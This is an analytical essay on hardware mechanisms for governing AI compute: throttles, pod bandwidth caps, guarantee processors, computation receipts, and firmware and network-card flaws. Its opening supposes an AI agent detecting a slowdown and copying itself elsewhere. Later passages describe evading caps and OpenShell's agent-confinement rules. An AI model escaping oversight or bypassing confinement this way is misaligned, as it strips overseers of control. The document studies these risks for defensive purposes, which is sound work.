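Additional chips are less help to a single agent that must finish each step of reasoning before starting the next. Splitting the model over more chips would recover some of the speed lost to throttling, but usually not all of it. An agent confined to the chips its operator has assigned also can't add more. Throttling is therefore more promising as a restraint on an agent than on the company that runs it.

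### Slowing or shutting down

The main argument for a throttle is that it buys time. As Ma and Forzani put it, a throttled system has to take longer over work of the same quality or fall back on a weaker model, and the delay lets people investigate. Suppose an agent needs two hours to break into another company's network. It spends one hour generating text and the other waiting for programs and websites to respond. A fivefold slowdown affects only the first hour, so the attack now takes six hours:

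5 × 1 hour + 1 hour = 6 hours

Four more hours could be enough for a security team that is already watching, but would make no difference if nobody looked until the next morning or if the agent had already sent a stolen password. The agent may also detect the slowdown, infer that it is under suspicion, and copy itself elsewhere sooner.

A shutdown leaves the agent no time to act, so it is the better choice when the danger is clear and serious. But it also interrupts everything else on the chip, possibly including something people depend on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists off-switches among the subjects that need research, mentions moving tasks such as driving onto specialised systems after a shutdown. A throttle avoids some of this disruption because the job keeps its progress and can return to full speed in microseconds if the alarm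 was false.

False alarms would be common with current detectors. Rahman and Tajdari's detector would wrongly flag 3,000 GPUs in 100,000. Shutting those GPUs down would lose all their work, while halving their speed would lose only half of it. But a real offender among the flagged chips would also keep running at half speed. Throttling reduces the harm from false alarms by about as much as it weakens the response to real violations, so it works best as a temporary measure while somebody checks.

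Large training runs complicate this, because the chips have to wait for each other at every step. If a false alarm makes one chip in a 10,000-chip run five times slower, the other 9,999 spend most of their time waiting, and the whole run slows down almost fivefold. An authority can therefore slow a whole training run a lot by throttling a few chips. The operator can restore the speed by replacing those chips, unless the authority can throttle chips faster than the operator can replace them.

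## Limits on joining chips into one training run

Licences and throttles act on one chip at a time, so an operator with enough chips can make up for either. But chips that train one model have to exchange data, so a regulator can also target the links between them. The simplest proposals cap the speed of links between groups of chips. More ambitious ones put a trusted processor on those links to control which chips may work together and add up the computation they do.

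### The fixed set

The RAND working paper that set out offline licensing in 2024 also proposed the "fixed set". Someone, such as the manufacturer, approves a group of chips, called a pod, that can exchange data at full speed with each other but much more slowly with anything outside the pod. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) quotes the paper's aim of preventing "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer". The owner of four gaming cards would be unaffected, but a buyer who imported ten thousand couldn't easily train a large model on them.

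A related proposal would limit links that leave the pod to 1 GB/s. Ansari traces the proposal to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. By comparison, NVIDIA lists 1.8 TB/s per GPU for fifth-generation NVLink, counting both directions. It is unclear whether the 1 GB/s limit would apply to each chip or to the whole pod, and the difference matters a lot.

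O’Gara and colleagues describe a design in which each chip may connect only to the others in its pod. Each chip also tests for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stops working if it detects one. In a looser version, called the adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners before exchanging data, and only a trusted party such as a regulator can change the maximum number of partners.

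Limiting how many other chips each chip can exchange data with doesn't limit the size of the cluster. In a ring, each chip exchanges data with only two neighbours, yet the ring can contain 100,000 chips. To limit cluster size, the chips therefore have to agree on one list of members for the whole cluster. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes chips that do this and also block the formation of any group whose total speed in FLOP per second exceeds a threshold.

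Most of the equipment in a cluster cannot easily detect the cluster's size. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. Cluster management software has information about the whole cluster, but the operator runs that software and may be able to alter it easily.

Hardware failures are another difficulty, because a pod with permanent membership shrinks whenever a chip fails. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with many of the interruptions caused by hardware faults. Letting the owner replace failed chips would keep the pod at full size, but an attacker may try to use the same procedure to add extra chips.

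A cloud company can already impose something like a fixed set on a tenant by placing the tenant's GPUs in one NVLink partition and having the network cards limit the traffic that leaves the group. Ansari rates such limits on cluster size, set outside the chips, as near-term and caps built into the chips as speculative. An operator can change its own network settings, so only a cap in the chips, or in other equipment it can't alter, would limit the operator itself.

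### What a 1 GB/s cap does to a training run

Suppose many eight-chip pods each train a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model on different text. The model, its gradients and the optimizer state take roughly 1.1 TB at a typical 16 bytes per parameter, which fits in the memory of eight Vera Rubin GPUs (about 2.3 TB). At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, the eight GPUs can process a batch of 130,000 tokens in about a second.

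The gradients take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. To average them, the pods can pass partial sums around a ring. With k pods, each pod sends

2 × (k − 1) ÷ k × 140 GB

which approaches 280 GB as the number of pods grows. Over one 1 GB/s link, that takes 280 seconds. If the pods synchronise after every one-second step, the chips spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

But the pods don't have to synchronise after every step. If they do so once every 500 steps, the average delay is

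280 seconds ÷ 500 = 0.56 seconds per step

and the run proceeds at about 64% of full speed. If each of the eight chips has its own 1 GB/s link, each can send an eighth of the data, and the whole exchange takes 35 seconds:

| Pods synchronise | Added time per step, one link per pod | Added time per step, one link per chip |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 280 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Every 500 steps | 0.56 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

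With a link for each chip and rare synchronisation, the cap makes a one-second step only 7% longer.

Developers can reduce the delay further by letting the chips keep computing while the data moves, though the chips then work with slightly outdated averages. The 500 steps between exchanges take 500 seconds and an exchange takes 280, so even a single link could finish one exchange before the next is due. Sending each number in four bits instead of sixteen would shorten the exchange to 70 seconds.

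A 1 GB/s cap is therefore crippling for conventional training and close to harmless for training that synchronises rarely.

### How well low-communication training works

In low-communication training, each pod trains its own copy of the model for perhaps several hundred steps. The pods then average the accumulated changes to the weights, instead of averaging gradients at every step. The copies diverge between averages, so the final model may be worse than one trained conventionally with the same computation. The usefulness of a bandwidth cap depends largely on how much worse the model is.

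Results so far favour the developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research in which distributed training needed two orders of magnitude less communication. In DeepMind's 2025 experiments, models at the billion-parameter scale reached similar quality to conventionally trained ones. According to Ansari's April 2026 survey, startups have also pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

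These models are much smaller than frontier models, so they don't prove that the method works at a trillion parameters. But 1 GB/s is eight gigabits per second, faster than most internet connections, so a cap at that level would not have stopped the startups.

A regulator also can't rely on a moderate loss of quality to deter anyone. Suppose synchronising rarely forces a developer to use 20% more computation to reach the same result, and the cap makes each step take 7% longer. The run then takes 1.2 × 1.07 ≈ 1.28 times as long. A state that has decided to break a treaty would probably accept a 28% delay.

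Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across pods, because the machines that generate attempts need little more than an occasional fresh copy of the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, sending that copy over a single 1 GB/s link takes 140 seconds.

A developer could also train several networks separately and combine them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues, in their 2025 proposal for guarantee processors, give the example of a mixture of experts, in which each network handles some of the inputs. A device in one pod would have no simple way to tell that its network is part of a larger system. They expect smaller experts to make a weaker system, so a size limit would still have some effect. (Many large mixture-of-experts models choose experts separately at every layer, which takes far more communication than this looser design.)

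*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that fixed sets should be used only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation. This seems right for a cap of 1 GB/s. Much lower caps might be more effective but would interfere with ordinary work.

### Tighter caps

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests links of more than 400 Gb/s inside a pod and about 1 Mb/s outside it, the latter being 1/8,000 of 1 GB/s. Sending 280 GB would take 26 days over one outside link and more than three days over eight. In a four-month run, the pods could synchronise about four times with one link each, or fewer than 40 times with eight. The paper describes this as a strong deterrent but says large training runs would still be possible.

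A pod could still serve a chatbot over a 1 Mb/s link, which carries about 31,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token. But loading a 140 GB model over that link would take 13 days, and loading 12 TB of training text would take three years.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' 2024 report suggests several ways to soften a cap:

- The limit could apply to the average over several days, so that owners can load data quickly at the start of a job.
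- Backups could leave at full speed if only the same cluster can decrypt them.
- The processor could lift the limit for a job that a regulator has signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe.

A limit on average bandwidth needs to be set carefully, because low-communication training also sends its data in bursts. At an average of 1 GB/s, a pod could send 605 TB in a week. Pods that synchronise every 500 seconds average only 0.56 GB/s, so they could send each burst at 400 Gb/s, in under six seconds, and the limit would barely slow them. At an average of 1 Mb/s, one link could send only 76 GB in a week, too little to load the model even once.

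*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a limit of around a hundred chips per pod might be effective against large training runs, but that inference becomes more efficient as pods grow to perhaps 128 chips. These numbers are close enough that one pod size might both hinder large training runs and allow efficient inference. However, a limit set in chips, unlike one set in FLOP per second, gets looser with each generation. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, 128 H100s would need about three years to perform 10^25 operations, whereas 128 Vera Rubin GPUs would need about four months.

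An owner could also evade the cap without defeating it on every chip. As O'Gara and colleagues explain, a few compromised devices could act as a bridge, carrying averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. Evading a licence on every chip takes much more work. The owner might also send data through the host's processor instead of the direct links between chips, which would be slower but might avoid the check.

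### A processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would let a device control more than the speed of a link. Its guarantee processor would have access to an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter the accelerator. The interlock can block data, encrypt it and record where it goes. The processor doesn't need to trust the accelerator's internal workings, which should make it easier to adapt the design to chips from different makers.

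The interlock could sit inside the accelerator, beside it, in its memory or in the network card. An interlock closer to the accelerator's arithmetic units has better coverage but must handle more data. On an H100, about 3 TB/s moves to and from memory, 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne still prefer the network card because it is easy to replace.

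NVLink traffic bypasses the network card, as it does a DPU. For the card to be the only way in, a tamper-resistant enclosure would have to contain every GPU that can exchange data without it. In a Vera Rubin system, the enclosure would have to hold the whole rack of 72 GPUs and its switches. The card could then control which racks work together, but not how the GPUs within a rack divide up the work. Controlling individual GPUs would also require an interlock on each GPU's NVLink ports.

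The guarantee processors would form an approved cluster as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor makes a list of the devices it needs to send to.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission. The authority returns a signed approval, with the public keys of the approved recipients and possibly a limit on bandwidth or time.
4. The processor creates a random session key for encrypting its outgoing data.
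5. It encrypts a copy of that session key for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the key and can check the approval themselves.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

A chip that isn't on the list can't read the traffic, even if someone connects it to the right cable. If the recipients also reject data from unapproved senders, the chip can't contribute results either.

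In an alternative version, the processor looks up public keys in a local table instead of asking the authority. This confirms that the other devices are genuine without relying on a live service, but it doesn't limit the size of the cluster unless the processor's own rules include a limit. The same hardware could therefore protect an operator's data without restricting the operator.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption at about 75 operations per byte. For an H100 that can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take

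900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of its computing power. The slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%, and all memory traffic about 11%. These are rough figures, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. Many network cards already contain such circuits, and O’Gara and colleagues note that the H100 has them for its connection to the host.

AI jobs often send the same data to many chips, so each device saves work by using one session key for all its recipients. However, an attacker who breaks into one device can read and forge messages from every device that sends to it. Switches that add up gradients in transit would also need guarantee processors, since they have to decrypt the gradients first.

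If full encryption takes too many resources, the sender could attach genuine signatures to only a secret, random selection of data blocks, and the recipient could check some of those. This would reveal widespread forgery with a fraction of the resources. But the data would remain readable, so an unapproved chip could still use it.

Even a fully encrypted cluster must send some data out unencrypted, because customers have to read the model's answers. The guarantee processor must therefore cap unencrypted traffic or have a way to determine what it contains.

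### Four ways to check a job

An approved cluster can still run a forbidden job. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways for the guarantee processor to check what the chips are doing.

The simplest method is to keep logs for auditors. The processor saves fingerprints of the chip's memory at random moments. Later, the developer hands over the full memory contents, the code and the input data, and auditors check that each saved state matches its fingerprint and follows from the one before. This can show that a training run went as the developer describes, but the audit takes a lot of skilled labour and exposes trade secrets. The developer could keep the logs sealed unless an incident occurs, or regulators could receive them after a delay. Either way, the audit comes too late to stop a forbidden run.

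A guarantee processor could instead scan unmodified jobs, using signals such as power, memory use and communication patterns. Developers wouldn't have to change their code or reveal it to outsiders. But the scan would give only a probability, and the studies of disguised training show that an evader who can test against the detector may learn to beat it. Keeping the detector secret would help, but states are unlikely to accept secret code in a device that controls their chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest rescanning old logs whenever the detector improves, so that someone who evades it today still risks discovery later, though this deters only violators who care about being caught.

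They also suggest running a language model on the protected hardware to review the code and usage records. The model might detect more elaborate disguises, but developers would have to trust that its verdict leaks no confidential information, and regulators would have to trust that code can't be designed to fool it.

A stricter approach requires the developer to declare the computation graph, which lists every operation and the data it uses. In the static version, the developer submits the whole graph before the job starts, so the guarantee processor can refuse a forbidden job. This suits jobs with a fixed sequence of operations, but not mixture-of-experts models, where the input determines which parts of the network run. In the dynamic version, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the processor checks the accumulated record at intervals.

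A declaration is useful only if the chip does what it lists. The guarantee processor can recompute a random sample of results and compare them with the chip's. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, the generation before Vera Rubin. If it rechecks one operation in 192 and a developer falsifies n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

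1 − (1 − 1/192)^n

The chance of detection is about 41% for 100 false operations and more than 99% for 1,000. These figures hold only if the developer can't predict the sample or feed the processor false memory readings. Petrie and Aarne treat false readings as an open problem for a processor in the network card, because that processor reads the GPU's memory through other components.

Storing the declarations may be harder than the proposal suggests. It assumes ten operations per second for each chip and one kilobyte per operation, so 100,000 chips would add 1 GB of records every second. But a GPU can finish hundreds of large matrix multiplications in a second. At 360 per second, the records would grow by 36 GB per second, and the rate could be higher because many operations are smaller. The processors would have to summarise the records as they go or describe repeated sequences compactly.

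If dynamic declaration works, it can establish facts such as how many operations went into a model or whether the chips computed gradients, but it can't show what people will do with the model. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most valuable target for research, and estimate that designing the language and the checks would take about 20 person-years.

Finally, the hardware could accept jobs only from an approved framework, meaning a software library with a restricted set of functions. If developers have to enter the number and size of the layers, for example, the model's size is trivial to check. The framework could also omit functions that a forbidden job would need. This approach avoids most false alarms, but developers have to adapt their code and wait for the framework to support new methods. Adapting an existing library such as PyTorch would be quicker than writing a new one, but its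 programmers didn't write it to withstand attacks by its own users.

An operator that wants to limit a tenant or an AI agent could use any of the four with much weaker hardware, because the operator controls the building and can install the checks itself. When a government wants to limit an operator, all four work only if the operator cannot run the accelerator without the guarantee processor.

### Counting computation across chips

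Licence meters can't cap a single training run because they don't record which model a chip's computation went into. Such a cap requires a count of computation that stays attached to the data as it moves between chips.

Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors attach a signed "receipt" to each result, stating how much computation went into it. A chip that uses the result adds its own computation to the receipt and passes on the new version. By the end of training, the receipt attached to the model's weights records everything that contributed to them.

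Double counting is the main difficulty. Suppose developers train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, copy the checkpoint to two other groups of chips, and have each group train its copy with another 10^24 FLOP. They then merge the two copies by averaging their weights. Each copy took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so adding the two totals gives 8 × 10^24, which counts the original training twice.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each source, normally one chip's session since it was last switched on. When a processor receives data, it compares the attached log with its own. If both have an entry for the same source, it keeps the larger number. It adds up the entries only when it needs a total. With each group of chips combined into one row, the logs look like this:

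| Source | First copy | Second copy | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chips | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| First group | 10^24 | – | 10^24 |
| Second group | – | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Total | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |

A guarantee processor could enforce a limit by blocking any operation that would push the total over it. With a limit of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the processor would allow both copies but block merging them.

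Requiring pods to pass on their logs with their data solves several problems that a bandwidth cap can't. A pod that synchronises only once every 500 steps must still send its log. The requirement also covers reinforcement learning, because the machines that generate attempts send their count with the text to the machines that update the weights. The count might miss some discarded attempts if the machine that made them never sends anything afterwards.

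The total can also be too high. A chip's counter includes everything the chip has done in the session, whether or not that work affected the data it is sending. If a chip spends a week serving customers and then joins a training run, that week's computation counts towards the new model's total. To reset the counter, the operator has to switch the chip off for long enough to clear its memory. Overcounting is a reasonable error for a regulator to accept, but it makes moving chips between jobs harder.

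The log is fairly small, at about 30 bytes per entry, or 30 MB for a cluster of a million sources. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. That is true for gradients sent once a second, but sending the whole log with frequent small messages would be a heavy burden, so a real system would probably send only the changes.

### Data from outside

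The count is most vulnerable to data that arrives without a log. A developer could train a model up to the limit, export the weights, and load them, disguised as training data, into a new run whose count would start from zero.

As one remedy, the guarantee processor could record a fingerprint of all outside data, which an auditor would later match against data they have inspected. Checking every file in a training set of many terabytes would be impractical, so auditors might inspect random samples and verify where the data came from. Small amounts of data could enter unexplained as long as the processor keeps a running total.

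Another remedy is to delay a chip's use of outside data. If the delay is three months and each run is limited to 10^26 FLOP, a developer needs ten runs to reach 10^27 FLOP, and the nine waits between them add 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months.) AI moves so quickly that this would make chaining runs unattractive.

They also suggest that a delay of only seconds could prevent developers from secretly combining simultaneous runs. That works for conventional training, where every step would have to wait. But if pods synchronise only once every 500 one-second steps, a five-second delay slows them by at most 1%. The delay would have to last many minutes or hours to slow training much, and customers of an inference service couldn't wait that long. For low-communication training, the running total of unexplained data is therefore the more important safeguard.

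Synthetic data makes the rule harder to define. If developers train a small model on textbooks written by a large one, the small model gains some of the large model's abilities. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether all the computation behind the large model counts toward the small model's total or none of it does, and neither choice is obviously right. Counting it would require a log that records which model wrote the text.

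### What exists so far

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in 2024 that a proof of concept was under way, using off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not aim to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. Such a device can help classify a job, but it can't block anything because it isn't on the data path.

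The 2026 tests of SADRA and WADJET suggest that hardware can check permissions quickly. But SADRA checks access to memory, and WADJET checks jobs on a single small accelerator. Neither counts computation across a cluster. An interlock for a current network card would also have to handle 800 Gb/s.

In April 2026 Ansari classed guarantee processors as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and noted that the literature had not yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through one. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

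The rules not yet built include the chip-level fixed set, clusters that need an outside authority's approval, and a count of operations that follows a model from chip to chip. Encryption circuits and programmable network cards already exist, so much of the remaining work is making the parts trustworthy and getting them to work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, and think deployment could come within two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly estimates that states could verify AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate, mutually verified facility for confidential checks.

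## Attacks through firmware and management systems

Components that enforce rules outside the host run their own code, which attackers can target. Attackers have exploited a flaw in a widely used management controller. In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed flaws that could let a cloud tenant run code on the network cards meant to confine that tenant.

### What moving a rule off the host changes

A rule on a separate card survives the takeover of the host's kernel, which a hostile job can attack more easily than almost anything else in the machine. In return, the operator has more to defend:

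- a second operating system, on the card,
- a management network that reaches every card and BMC,
- direct access from the card to the host's memory,
- signing keys that can approve new firmware,
- the update path that delivers it,
- and central controllers that each configure many machines.

An intruder who gains control of the management network or a signing key could take over a whole data centre, rather than the one server they usually get by taking over a host. Argus reads the server's memory to look for intruders, but an intruder on the card could use the same access to copy passwords or model weights, unless the server's IOMMU or a TEE prevents this.

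The exchange is worthwhile only if the new components are much harder to attack than the kernel. The record of BMCs is not encouraging.

### Management controllers

AMI writes BMC firmware for servers from many brands. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, catalogued as CVE-2024-54085. An attacker who could reach the BMC over a network could disguise a request as one from the server's own host, and the firmware would accept it without a login. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this gave the attacker full administrative control, enough to replace firmware, destroy hardware with excess voltage, or keep a server rebooting until somebody physically intervened.

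AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025, when there was no sign of attacks. Server makers then had to build the fix into their own updates, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that installing it required downtime. On 25 June, 106 days after AMI's fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*. The notices don't identify any victims, so it is unclear whether any AI clusters were attacked.

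Supermicro's best-documented problem is in the update process for its BMCs, which are supposed to accept only firmware that Supermicro has signed. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes a way around this check that was disclosed in January 2025. Researchers at the security company Binarly then defeated the fix and found a similar flaw in other products, which led to two more disclosures in September. The Hacker News (2025) explains that an attacker could make the check use a forged table from a part of the update file that the signature didn't cover. Two more flaws followed in January 2026, at least one of them caused by an incomplete fix, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. The problem was that the program applied the cryptography to the wrong data, not that the cryptography was flawed.

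The table summarises these flaws and some later ones. Its details also come from Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for the January pair, a later Supermicro *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026), *Critical authentication vulnerability discovered in Cisco Server Management module*, and IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-18849*. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

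| BMC flaw | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI, CVE-2024-54085 | Network connection, no login | Full control of the BMC | 10.0 | AMI versions 12.7 and 13.5 |
| Supermicro, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | BMC administrator | Their own firmware on the BMC | 6.6 and 6.4 | Updates, at least one incomplete |
| Supermicro, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 | BMC administrator | Their own firmware on the BMC | 7.2 | New firmware for each board |
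| Supermicro, mail settings | BMC administrator | Possibly permanent control of the BMC | 7.2 | Firmware update |
| Supermicro, CVE-2026-3821 | Authorised user | Can run code on the BMC | 8.8 | Firmware update |
| Cisco, CVE-2026-20093 | Network connection, no login | Administrator access | Critical | Cisco update |
| IBM Power, CVE-2026-18849 | BMC administrator | Can run code through the update process | Not stated | IBM update |

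Operators normally keep BMCs on a private network, which should put most of these flaws out of a tenant's reach. But Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 36,000 vulnerable BMCs directly on the internet.

A tenant who rents a whole server may also be able to reach the BMC from within that server. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious BMC firmware on a rented bare-metal server could remain after the tenant left and affect the next customer. Nitro's firmware protections are designed to prevent this.

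### Network cards and DPUs

NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs and ConnectX network cards are a harder target, but in July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed several flaws that a tenant could exploit. Two of them, CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351, involve virtual functions, slices of the card that an operator gives to individual virtual machines so that they can send packets without going through the host's kernel. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608* (2026) explains that a tenant with such a slice could send the card a malformed command, corrupt its memory and run code on it.

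A third flaw, CVE-2026-65094, is in the BlueField-3 software that presents virtual network devices to virtual machines. A user with few privileges inside one virtual machine could exploit it, according to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*. NVIDIA found the flaw itself and knew of no attacks at the time of disclosure.

These flaws undermine an important reason for using a DPU, which is that its rules should still hold after the host is compromised. An intruder can use such a flaw to attack the card directly from a virtual machine and may never need to take over the host. From the card, they could probably change the network rules for every tenant on the server.

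INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has records of two earlier flaws, *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) and *CVE-2025-23299* (2025). The fixed versions below come from AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) and Cyber Security News. Older product lines have their own fixed versions.

| Card flaw | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Severity | Fix |
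|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23256, BlueField | Local access | Can change the card's configuration | 8.7 | BlueField firmware 45.1020 |
| CVE-2025-23299, BlueField and ConnectX | High privileges | Can run code | 6.7 | For ConnectX-8 in Dell servers, 40.46.3048 |
| CVE-2025-23351, BlueField and ConnectX | A virtual function | Can run code on the card | 9.0 | Firmware 46.3008 |
| CVE-2026-65094, BlueField-3 | User in a virtual machine | Can run code | 9.0 | Virtio-net 25.10.6 |

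### GPU boards and switches

NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards have their own management controller, called the HMC, in addition to the server's BMC. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (March 2025) describes a flaw in Hopper boards, CVE-2024-0114, that let a BMC administrator become an administrator of the HMC. The flaw had a severity of 8.1, and NVIDIA fixed it in firmware version 1.6.0. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a similar flaw in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, with a severity of 6.7. An attacker who enters through a weak BMC may therefore also be able to reach the GPUs' controller.

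The known flaws in the GPUs' own firmware are less serious. The Hopper update also fixed CVE-2024-0141 (severity 6.8), which let a tenant with access to a GPU write to an unsupported register. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a misconfiguration, rated 4.2, that could let an attacker set an unsafe debugging level. The published descriptions of both flaws mention only denial of service, in which an attacker stops the machine from working. Neither describes a way to install unsigned firmware or reset a meter. This is mildly encouraging for licences enforced in GPU firmware, but no valuable limit depends on that firmware yet, so attackers have had less reason to look for flaws in it.

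A separate weakness is that the GPU still relies on the host for some of its protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, blocking the host from GPU memory depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states. The standard calls for accelerators that can block this access without the host's help.

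Switches need firmware updates too. In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed flaws in several products, including its switch operating system, NVOS for GB300, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026). An intruder who controls the switch that runs NMX-C could probably redraw the NVLink partitions that separate tenants.

### Flaws that need an administrator

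Most of the BMC flaws in the table require an administrator's login, which lowers their severity scores. The lower scores make sense for a cloud company, whose tenants don't have such a login, but not for a government trying to limit the operator, who does. If the government relied on signed BMC firmware, the operator could use the Supermicro flaws to replace that firmware with its own.

This assumption lowers the flaws' severity scores. Supermicro's January 2026 flaws score 7.2 because the attacker needs high privileges. If the attacker needed no privileges and everything else stayed the same, they would score 9.8. The same change would raise the score of the HMC flaw in GB200 systems from 6.7 to 8.4.

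The July 2026 BlueField flaws, by contrast, are serious for a cloud company but matter less to a regulator, because an operator who already controls its own DPUs doesn't need to break into them from a virtual machine. A regulator therefore can't use published severity scores to decide which flaws to worry about.

### Independent reviews

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* is the most detailed public review of BMC firmware. NVIDIA's security researchers examined a firmware package for data-centre servers from AMI, one of the company's suppliers, without access to the source code. They reported 18 flaws and nine working exploits. The firmware encrypted users' passwords but stored the keys beside them. One flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt, before the BMC had checked the password. The firmware also lacked several protections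 that have been standard on ordinary computers for years, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

The researchers then moved from the BMC to the host, where they opened a command shell without a password. They also showed that an intruder could switch off Secure Boot by writing to the chip that stores the server's start-up settings. Moving a rule from the host to the BMC can therefore leave both worse protected, unless the BMC's firmware is much better written than it was here. AMI has since patched the flaws.

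AWS commissioned the security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro's design, and NCC Group published its conclusions in 2023. The review focused on AWS's claims that its employees cannot log in to Nitro servers and that no administrative interface gives them access to customers' data there. NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims, which is useful evidence that Nitro protects customers from Amazon's staff. But a design review would probably miss a coding error like Supermicro's. NCC Group also didn't examine whether Nitro could restrain Amazon as a company, and Amazon has never claimed that it could.

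Some operators do their own testing. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, found the flaw in Supermicro's mail settings. There seems to be no public review of BlueField as thorough as NVIDIA's study of AMI.

### Small checks and flexible rules

A DPU that runs Linux has too much code to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. Because of the July 2026 flaws, it wasn't tamper-proof either, even against software in a virtual machine.

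A small fixed-function block, like the one in SADRA, is harder to attack because it can't run new instructions, which leaves an attacker far less to exploit with a malformed request. However, software still has to load the block's table of permissions, and anyone who controls that software can change what the block allows. The designers also have to get the circuit right the first time, because a firmware update can't fix an error in finished silicon.

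Fixed logic can apply only simple rules. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining AI agents, can apply much more detailed ones, such as allowing some kinds of web request to a site and refusing others. On 17 November 2026, stack.watch listed 13 newly published flaws in OpenShell, at least six of which let a program get around its network rules. In one case, OpenShell and the destination server interpreted the same request differently, so a program could hide a second, forbidden request inside an allowed one. In another, connections already open when an administrator changed the rules continued to follow the old ones.

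Moving this software to a DPU would protect it from the host's kernel but wouldn't correct these mistakes. A DPU could also cause the second mistake on its own, unless it deletes its stored decisions about open flows whenever a rule changes.

Governance proposals call for mechanisms that are both flexible and reliable. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to run general-purpose code and accept new rules over time, and they also want outsiders to be able to confirm that it contains no backdoors. An open-source design on a dedicated processor would be easier to check than proprietary GPU firmware, but every new kind of rule adds code to audit. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who is sceptical of such schemes, describes the same trade-off for chip licences: firmware is cheaper per chip and easier to change than fixed hardware, but it is easier to defeat because it is prone to the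 usual software flaws.

A sensible compromise is to put a simple, fixed limit underneath the flexible rules. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical cap on the bandwidth leaving the area that holds a company's model weights. The cap doesn't need to interpret traffic and should still prevent theft of the weights if the more complicated defences fail. Simple checks can't replace the complicated ones, though. The draft standard also warns of attacks that smuggle data out by combining several operations, each permitted by itself, and a check that approves operations one at a time would allow every step.

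### When every machine has the same flaw

Enforcement across thousands of machines is much weaker if one attack can defeat it on all of them. Rohlf argues that the cost of defeating a chip limit should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. If an attacker has to spend $20,000 extracting a unique key from each chip, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $200 million. If a firmware flaw that costs $5 million to find works on all of them, the cost falls to $500 per chip, and unlocking additional chips costs almost nothing.

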